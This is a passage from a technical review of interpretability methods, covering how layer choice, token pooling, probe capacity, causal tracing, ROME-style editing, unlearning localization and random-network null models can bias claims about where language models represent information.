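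Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller bias. They probed 12 layers with 800 examples per task, and chose the layer for each third of the data by its accuracy on the other two thirds. The highest accuracy at any layer exceeded the accuracy of layers chosen this way by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Twelve equally good layers with a true accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors would give a bias of about 0.026. More data, fewer layers and correlated errors all help explain the small bias. They acknowledge that they didn't completely separate choosing a layer from evaluating it, because the probes that helped choose a layer for one third of the data had partly trained on that third. They had decided in advance to restate their earlier results if the bias both exceeded 0.03 and grew with model depth, but these conditions weren't both met.

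*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, but on weaker evidence. It compares a simpler procedure with one that picks the probe's settings in an inner round of testing and scores them in a separate outer round. The simpler procedure scored 0.005 higher in one model and 0.026 lower in another. However, the simpler procedure used a fixed number of dimensions instead of picking the best, which left less room for bias. The scores also varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between folds, enough to hide a bias of 0.02.

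Testing the selected layer on held-out data corrects the accuracy estimate but doesn't make the choice of layer more reliable. In the example with 32 equally good layers, an analyst who uses separate data will correctly report an accuracy of 0.70 but will still name a layer that another sample would probably not have selected. Someone who only needs a working monitor can ignore this problem. To support a localization claim, the analyst needs to show how much the selected layer varies, for instance by repeating the selection on resampled data and reporting every layer that wins. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve across layers, which at least lets readers see a plateau.

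Significance tests should also account for how the layer was chosen. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the probes had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. To find out how well such probes do by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer. This is a good test for a layer chosen in advance. The best of several layers should instead be compared with the best layer in each shuffled run, because picking the highest of several scores raises both results.

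### Which token to read

A language model produces one activation per token at each layer, but a linear probe takes only one activation as input. Analysts usually use the last token's activation or average over all tokens, and this choice can change the curve of probe accuracy across layers. In Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition probe was close to 50% accurate on the last token before the first layer, where the activation represents only that token. Averaging over all tokens made it 87% accurate there, because the average reflects which words the text contains. The last-token curve suggests that the model computes whether a text expresses ambition, while the averaged curve suggests that most of this information is in the vocabulary.

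Neither probing the last token nor averaging across tokens is best for every concept. Acharya and colleagues probed the tokens of the word itself and found that the last token was better for a word's last letter, while an average was better for its first letter. Bajwa and Poesio compared five probe designs on three behaviors. For recognizing high-stakes situations in new data, averaging gave an AUC of 0.774 and the last token 0.686 with the same type of probe. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, the last token gave 0.879 and averaging 0.802. The sycophantic and honest replies in their data differed mainly in the final word, and averaging diluted that difference.

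Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for all five probe designs using one of them, a difference of averages with all tokens pooled. For sycophancy this gave layer 19, although that design turned out to be the worst of the five at detecting it. A last-token probe might have peaked at a different layer, so the choice of layer 19 depends partly on how they pooled the tokens.

### How much of the work the probe does

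A high accuracy can come from the probe as well as from the model. Given enough parameters and data, a probe can learn a task from any activations that still identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a task such as labeling parts of speech, they built a control task in which every word has a fixed but random label. "Run" might always be 3 and "blue" always 7. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. They defined

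selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control, and another scores 98% and 92%. The second probe is slightly more accurate but much less selective (a gap of 6 points between the two tasks, compared with 27), so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't make MLP probes more selective, but other forms of regularization did. The best layer of ELMo, an early language model, depended on whether they measured accuracy or selectivity. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, while probes on the second were substantially more selective.

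*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe can do no better than memorize each word's label. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the wider disagreement that followed. Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, so that its accuracy can be attributed to the model, and others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present.

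Powerful probes are awkward for localization because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the activations of all tokens together can't contain more information about the input than they did one layer earlier. With unlimited data, a perfect probe that read every token would never improve with depth. When a linear probe's accuracy rises with depth, it is because the model has put the information in a form or position that is easier for the probe to read. This is sensible to measure, but the result always depends on which probe is used.

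Another experiment by Abdelwahab and colleagues shows that a probe's capacity can change how the layers rank. They compressed Llama-3-8B's activations to fewer dimensions and trained a smaller ambition probe on each version.

| Probe parameters | 20 | 40 | 80 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Layer 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Layer 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

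With a 20-parameter probe, layer 15 is marginally the best of the three layers. With 80 parameters, it is the worst, behind layer 1, and with all 4,096, it leads layer 1 by ten points. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue from these results that the concept is in the activations rather than the probe, because even small probes do fairly well. But layer 15's rank changes with probe size, so comparisons between layers seem less secure than the claim that the concept is readable at all.

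Recent studies mostly use linear probes, and many add a control with shuffled labels. This control can reveal errors in the procedure, such as test data leaking into training, but it doesn't measure memorization as Hewitt and Liang's control does, because their random labels stay the same for each word. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe with shuffled labels scored 12.0% and the real probe 83.1%. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, tested on the real ones and got about 50%. Any probe would score about 50% on that test, however powerful it was, because random training labels contain nothing useful about the real test labels.

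Acharya and colleagues compared each probe with the best predictor that sees only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. When they removed the question from the prompt, the probe for the last letter seemed to keep half of its signal measured against always guessing the most common answer, but it kept none measured against the word-only predictor. They also kept every word in the test data out of the training data. In an early trial with only about 100 words and a random split, a probe for a word's most frequent letter had been 100% accurate, with its peak at layer 2. When they held out whole words from the same small pool, accuracy was 36%, barely above the 31% from guessing the most common answer, which showed that the layer 2 peak was due to memorization.

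### When the type of probe changes the curve

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The probes had to recover spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another, from the text. Scores near 0 mean that almost nothing is readable. The MLP probe's best early-layer score was 0.214, at layer 2, and it scored only 0.086 at the last layer. The linear probe scored lower in the early layers, but the MLP's advantage had disappeared by layer 10. An analyst using an MLP probe could therefore place spatial relations near the start of the model, where a linear probe would show much less.

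The MLP's early success is probably weak evidence about CLIP. The same type of probe scored 0.218 when it received a list of the words in the text instead of activations, so at layer 2 it was most likely computing the relation itself. The study's main conclusion, that CLIP loses spatial information by its last layer, held for both probes.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a vision model that recognizes individual gorillas. They probed each layer for the gorilla's sex with two standard linear methods, logistic regression and a support vector machine, and the two curves were nearly identical. Regularization strength also made little difference in the second half of the model, where it changed the AUC by 0.008 on average. In the earliest layers, however, strong regularization lowered the scores, which would make the concept seem to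 emerge later.

This agreement is limited evidence that probe type doesn't matter, because both methods fit a linear boundary. A third linear method, the difference between the two groups' averages, peaked at an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) provides a fairer test by comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones. It reports that the nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

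### Information the model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe can pick up what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which later layers never read. A model might compute a noun's grammatical number at layer 5 and use it to choose a verb at layer 9. Unless a later layer removes that information, a probe will still find it at layer 20. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a property into half of the inputs at random. Probes could decode the property even though it was irrelevant to the task.

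Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where interventions change a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. Choosing the most accurate probe would therefore have selected tokens that no longer affected the answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B pointed to a wide region from layer 0 to layer 15. The layer where interventions mattered was layer 5, but the probe's results did not distinguish it from the rest of that region.

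To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove it and see whether the behavior changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this approach for features such as parts of speech. In the simplest version, u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If this is done for every text, a probe that reads only that direction gets the same value each time. If the model's answers get worse, and removing random directions does much less harm, the model was probably using something along u. A null result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also exist along other directions.

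The choice of what to measure after removing a direction matters as much as the choice of what to remove. Henry found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, and calls the direction causal. Because the outcome was this separation rather than the text the model wrote, the result shows that later layers inherit the information from earlier ones, but not that any behavior depends on it.

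Palit and colleagues traced which learned features in Gemma 2 2B contribute to a toxicity probe's score and which contribute to the model's next token. Removing the features identified only for the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top next token. Removing those identified only for the token changed the token every time and barely affected the score. They conclude that separate mechanisms represent toxicity and produce the output. Some of this separation results from how the features were selected, because the first group excludes every feature already known to affect the token. Removing the features identified for both lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of cases, so the model does seem to use part of what the probe reads.

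Researchers can add a direction instead of removing it, which is called steering. Bajwa and Poesio chose one layer to detect each behavior and a block of five layers to steer the model's judgment of whether a text showed that behavior.

| Behavior | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

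For two of the three behaviors, the layers where steering best controls the model's judgment come about ten layers before the one where a probe reads the behavior best. But an intervention's effect also depends on its depth. A change at layer 6 passes through 25 more layers, which can amplify it, while a change at layer 20 passes through far fewer. Removal has the opposite bias, because the model has more layers left to rebuild what it lost at an early layer. The layer with the largest effect therefore isn't necessarily where the model forms its judgment.

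## Layer ranges in causal tracing and model editing

Researchers who edit a model's weights also have to choose a layer, and for factual knowledge they have often relied on causal tracing. This method corrupts a prompt with noise, restores the model's original activations one location at a time, and records which restorations bring back the correct answer. If restoring activations in the middle layers has the largest effect, researchers edit a middle layer. They can then test the localization directly by checking whether edits work best in the layers where restoration had the largest effect.

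### Three runs of the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the clean run, they recorded every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean activation at one token and layer. The indirect effect of that activation is

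P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

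One MLP's output is only a small part of the residual stream, and restoring it alone has little effect. Researchers therefore restore a window of adjacent MLPs together. With a window of five, the effect plotted at layer 15 is the joint effect of layers 13 to 17.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, so their claim was about a range of layers.

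### From the peak to the edit

They tested this by changing facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key, k, and the MLP's output, Wk, is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about the subject. It then updates the matrix:

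W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to reduce the change to their outputs. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, then for a key with a cosine of 0.6 to k, the output would change 60% as much as the output for k, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

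When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. On average, then, editing worked best in roughly the same region that tracing identified. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on averaged traces. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers.

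### Moving and enlarging the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran an early systematic test of these tracing choices. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, using 145 pairs of prompts, and compared the results with those from adding noise. The MLP effects in GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak.

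They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. In the IOI task, the name-copying heads usually give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When a replacement swapped the names' roles, the heads kept this pattern and attended mostly to the newly correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. But noise doesn't always exaggerate localization, since replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

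The metric affected which token seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

An analyst who corrupted the input with noise and measured probability would emphasize the last token, as the original study did. With the same corruption but logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens together had the larger effect. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In one IOI test, corruption had already lowered the right name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 more.

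Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring all the MLPs in a window at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the higher peak is an effect of the whole window and can't be attributed to its center layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommended corrupting prompts by replacing tokens rather than adding noise, measuring logit difference rather than probability, and testing single layers before windows.

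Near the ends of the model, using a window can also shift the peak. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that with a window of ten layers, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. The effect therefore seems to peak at layer 5 for many facts, and those peaks move toward layer 1 with smaller windows.

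The peak layer also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few hand-picked examples, but anyone who edits only the peak layer would have to choose which phrasing to rely on. Training can also shift the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

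Some differences in layer range come from tracing different kinds of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found peaks at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, but at layers 13–15 for specific instances of the same rules. A peak for one form of a rule is therefore a poor guide to where another form will peak, though this doesn't make tracing unreliable.

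### 652 facts, one by one

Tracing and editing can agree on average even if they disagree about individual facts, so Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built by pairing true facts with false replacements. For each fact, they traced the MLPs with a window of five and kept the largest effect at any token for each layer. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at each of nine layers and calculated

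rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

The correlation between tracing effect and editing score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. It should be positive if a fact is easiest to change at the layer where causal tracing locates it. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

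They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer probably explains 94.7% of the variance mainly because edits at the last layer do badly. This leaves little variance for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts is a fairer test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing contributed little even when there was plenty of variance left to explain.

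The result also held when Hase and colleagues changed the window size, the dataset and the model, and when they localized facts by setting activations to zero. Tracing added only 0.2 points when they kept just the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. It should have added more if the result arose only because facts were spread too widely for the layer to matter.

### Making the edit more like the trace

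Tracing restores a true answer after noise, while ROME inserts a false answer into a normal prompt. To test whether this mismatch explained the lack of a relation between tracing results and rewrite scores, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. They also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning at one or five layers with a limit on how far the weights could move. The table shows how much more of the variation in rewrite scores, in percentage points, tracing explained once the layer was known.

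| Goal of the edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Produce the answer the model gives under noise | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Force the true answer despite noise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

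The relation partly returned in the last row, where the edit has the same noisy input and the same goal as the trace. The gain from fine-tuning was statistically significant, but the choice of layer alone still explained 63–70% of the variation. This success has little practical value, because nobody needs to edit a model so that it answers correctly when its input is noise. Erasing a fact is much closer to what developers want, and tracing was almost useless for it.

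### Did the localization fail?

One reading of these results is that causal tracing doesn't find where individual facts are stored. The effects of noise, windows and wording all support this reading. But the traces must contain some information, because they predicted something in the last row of the table.

Hase and colleagues prefer another reading, in which tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 1 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris". An edit that makes layer 12 subtract 5 will change the answer to "Paris", even though layer 12 did not contribute to the original answer.

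They raise an objection to their own explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. ROME may avoid this problem because, for each edit, it searches for a value that later layers can use when it is added at the chosen layer.

The second reading explains more, because poor tracing could account for the missing correlation but not for ROME's success at nearly every layer. When an edit works at almost any layer, even knowing exactly where the model stores each fact would help little in predicting whether the edit will succeed. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, which implies some of this flexibility, but ROME also rewrote facts well outside the middle layers.

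### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often support a claim about where a behavior is located by editing that part of the model and observing the expected change. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same edit would succeed elsewhere. Suppose an edit works 95% of the time at the right location and 90% of the time at a wrong one. A researcher who was 50% confident in the location should be only about 51% confident after a success, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

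In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar case. They started from an earlier result in which probes selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, and shifting those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. The localization looked excellent at first, because the same method worked far better on these heads than on 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

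However, the method computed each shift from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads, which could have favored the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set. The chosen heads then did about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers, but random heads often did just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. At that rate, more than 200 of the model's heads would each work alone, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

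The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may still have a special connection to truthfulness. The experiment covers only one behavior in one model, but it shows why an edit at the claimed location should be compared with equally well-optimized edits elsewhere. If the edits elsewhere fail, success at the claimed location is much better evidence that the behavior is located there.

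### Choices in judging the edit

Editors also choose what counts as success. In CounterFact, an edit is effective if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. A second score applies this test to rephrased prompts, and a third checks that similar subjects keep their true answers. Meng and colleagues reported these percentages for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
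|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

The three methods look equally good when tested only on the edited prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning also changed many facts it should have left alone, and limited fine-tuning often failed when the prompt was reworded. Side-effect tests can also be too weak to detect damage. On another benchmark, zsRE, the score for unrelated facts stayed between 23% and 25% for the unedited model and every editing method, because the test facts had so little to do with the edited ones.

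The best layer also depends on which of these measures are used. Hase and colleagues checked whether an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for example by making the model treat an island as a university campus. Later layers did better on this test, while earlier ones generally did better on the others. Including this test in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best ones toward the middle. Hase and colleagues had also tuned the editing methods' settings at layer 6 in GPT-J, which may have given that layer a small advantage.

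*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to choose layers in Gemma 3, and here too the best method depends on which generalization score is used. The paper reports that choosing layers separately for each input generalizes best. That method scored highest on fine-grained generalization, at 76.25 compared with 75.01 for layers chosen by tracing and 70.90 for the last three layers. However, it scored lowest on ordinary generalization, at 91.09 compared with 93.33 for tracing and 93.09 for the last three layers.

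### Facts planted in known weights

Tests on ordinary models can't show whether localization was poor or location doesn't matter, because nobody knows where the facts are stored. In two recent studies, researchers avoided this problem by planting the facts themselves. Both studies concern unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on facts about fictitious authors, updating only a random 10% of the vectors that the MLPs' neurons add to the output. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, targeting the true location never gave a statistically significant advantage (every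 p-value was above 0.3). Five random seeds per comparison may be too few to detect a modest benefit, but many of the differences were tiny. With one method, the trade-off score was 0.593 at the true location and 0.586 at the random one.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They planted personal details of invented people in known individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how well each unlearning method's changes distinguished those weights from the others. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method had an AUC of 0.515, barely above chance. A method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. It also made the model forget the addresses about as well as the best existing method did, and the addresses were less likely to resurface after further training.

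These results don't necessarily conflict. Lee and colleagues mainly tested what the model could still output straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the information back. Changing other weights could suppress an answer without removing the information behind it. But the second study provides weaker evidence about location, because the method that was given the right weights also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the location. That method's advantage in preventing leaks also disappeared for phone and driver's license numbers, where the best existing method was equally resistant.

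The kind of localization may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared layers found by tracing effects on the output with layers that seemed to look up the fact. For facts about athletes, the researchers identified the lookup layers as those where a probe's accuracy in predicting the athlete's sport rose rapidly. Editing the layers found by output tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the edited facts. These results support using localization to make durable edits, but not the usual practice of choosing the layer with the largest effect on the answer.

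### Choosing a layer now

Tracing still gives a rough idea of where to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Both tracing and editing favored early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, the same region as in ordinary language models. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also found that words and layers with larger average tracing effects gave better edits.

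Choosing a separate layer for each fact may not be worth the effort. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer in three models and compared its best layer with one fixed layer for the whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL on zsRE, the fixed layer was 99.9% accurate and the individually chosen layers 100%. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 82.6% and the individually chosen layers 89.0%. The layer that causal tracing selected scored 68.9%.

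Datta and colleagues also found that layers selected by tracing were better than randomly selected ones, but that their own gradient-based method usually selected better layers than tracing did. In GPT-2 XL, the gradient-based method's average advantage over tracing was only about 2% on a score that combines success and side effects. Tracing therefore helps somewhat in choosing a good layer for a whole dataset, even though it helps little in choosing one for a particular fact.

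Papers differ in how they use localization to choose which weights to change. *Moir* still edits the block of adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect, though it gives the block's length as seven layers in one place and six in another. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), on unlearning, instead treats localization as one input in choosing which weights to update. The evidence favors the second approach. Someone editing a model can try several layers on a separate set of facts and keep whichever works best, without claiming that the model stores the facts there.

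## What robustness checks can and cannot show

Wang and Veitch tested a localization by training edits at random locations as well as at the claimed one. Other researchers resample the prompts, change the settings or shuffle the labels. In each check, the researcher changes one thing, repeats some or all of the analysis, and compares the results. A check can therefore reveal only errors that depend on what the researcher changed.

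| Check | Typical use | What changes | Compared with | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Circuits | The sample of prompts | Results from other samples | Noise from a small sample | Any bias that all the samples share |
| Changed settings | Circuits | Ablation, cut-off, metric or seed | Results under other settings | Dependence on one arbitrary setting | Mistakes common to every setting tried |
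| Matched random sets | Circuits, editing | The components removed or edited | Random components, equal in number and often in layer | Damage that any set of that size would do | Components that every task needs |
| Held-out prompts | Probing, circuits | The prompts in the final test | Scores on the prompts used for the search | Scores inflated by the search | Shortcuts that work on both sets |
| Transfer across conditions | Editing, circuits | Wording, task or training run | Scores in the original condition | Results tied to one template | Heads that only help to output the answer |
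| Randomized networks | Probing, SAEs | The model's weights | The same analysis of random models | Patterns already present in the input | Other explanations of the trained model |
| Shuffled labels | Probing | The labels | The same analysis with wrong labels | Data leaks and chance fits | Information the model never uses |

A result can pass several checks and still be wrong. If every prompt in a dataset contains the same misleading cue, every bootstrap sample and every held-out set will contain it too, and the search will find the same wrong attention heads each time.

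### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using standard analyses of the time, they tested a great many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity seemed to track the emotional scenes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The researcher runs a complete analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, to see whether the analysis still finds it. The paper's example is a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averages the activations over each sentence, and splits each layer's averages into principal components, the directions along which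 they vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

Chance can explain the correlations, since the BERT researchers tested many components. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after that correction. The probe can succeed even when the model's weights are random, because the activations still depend on whether a sentence contains "awful", and the probe can learn to use that.

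The paper distinguishes four ways an interpretability claim can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for instance because the researcher allowed only single neurons and the model spreads the behavior over many.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
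- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes the concept.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics deals with the estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch.

### Why 20 random networks can be enough

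To turn a null model into a test, the researcher runs the same analysis on B random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Suppose that B is 20 and the trained network beats all 20 random networks. If training made no difference to the score, all 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would have a 1/21 (0.048) chance of doing so. Adding 1 to the count includes the trained network among the possible draws and keeps the p-value from being zero. With 20 draws, a single random network that does as well as the trained one raises p to 2/21 (0.095), above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 (0.0099).

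The BERT researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. At the 5% level, this means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. For parts of speech, every layer seemed informative compared with a simple baseline, but only the middle layers beat the random networks.

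On the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. The model seems to build up information about location, but a researcher who compared its layers only with guessing would credit them with a lot of information that was already in the embeddings.

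The choice of null model is another researcher degree of freedom. Randomizing the whole network shows whether training matters, but it gives only weak support for the claim that layer 8 matters more than layer 7. Randomizing one layer at a time is more relevant to that claim. Neither null shows that a layer lacks the information being studied. Part-of-speech information is present in BERT's early layers, but much of it comes from the words themselves.

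### Readable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described what activates the feature and then used that description to judge which tokens had been highlighted correctly.

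In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the text. As long as each token keeps the same embedding, even a random network responds to it consistently, and an SAE can learn an easily described feature for it.

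Features from trained models can still be meaningful. Among smaller models, the trained versions scored noticeably higher than the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers also responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. But a feature that only detects particular words can also get a high description score, so a researcher who claims to have found a learned concept has to rule that out.

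In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs nearly matched normal ones on description scores (0.87 vs. 0.90 for normal SAEs), probing with a few features (0.69 vs. 0.72), and using features to edit the model's behavior (0.73 vs. 0.72).

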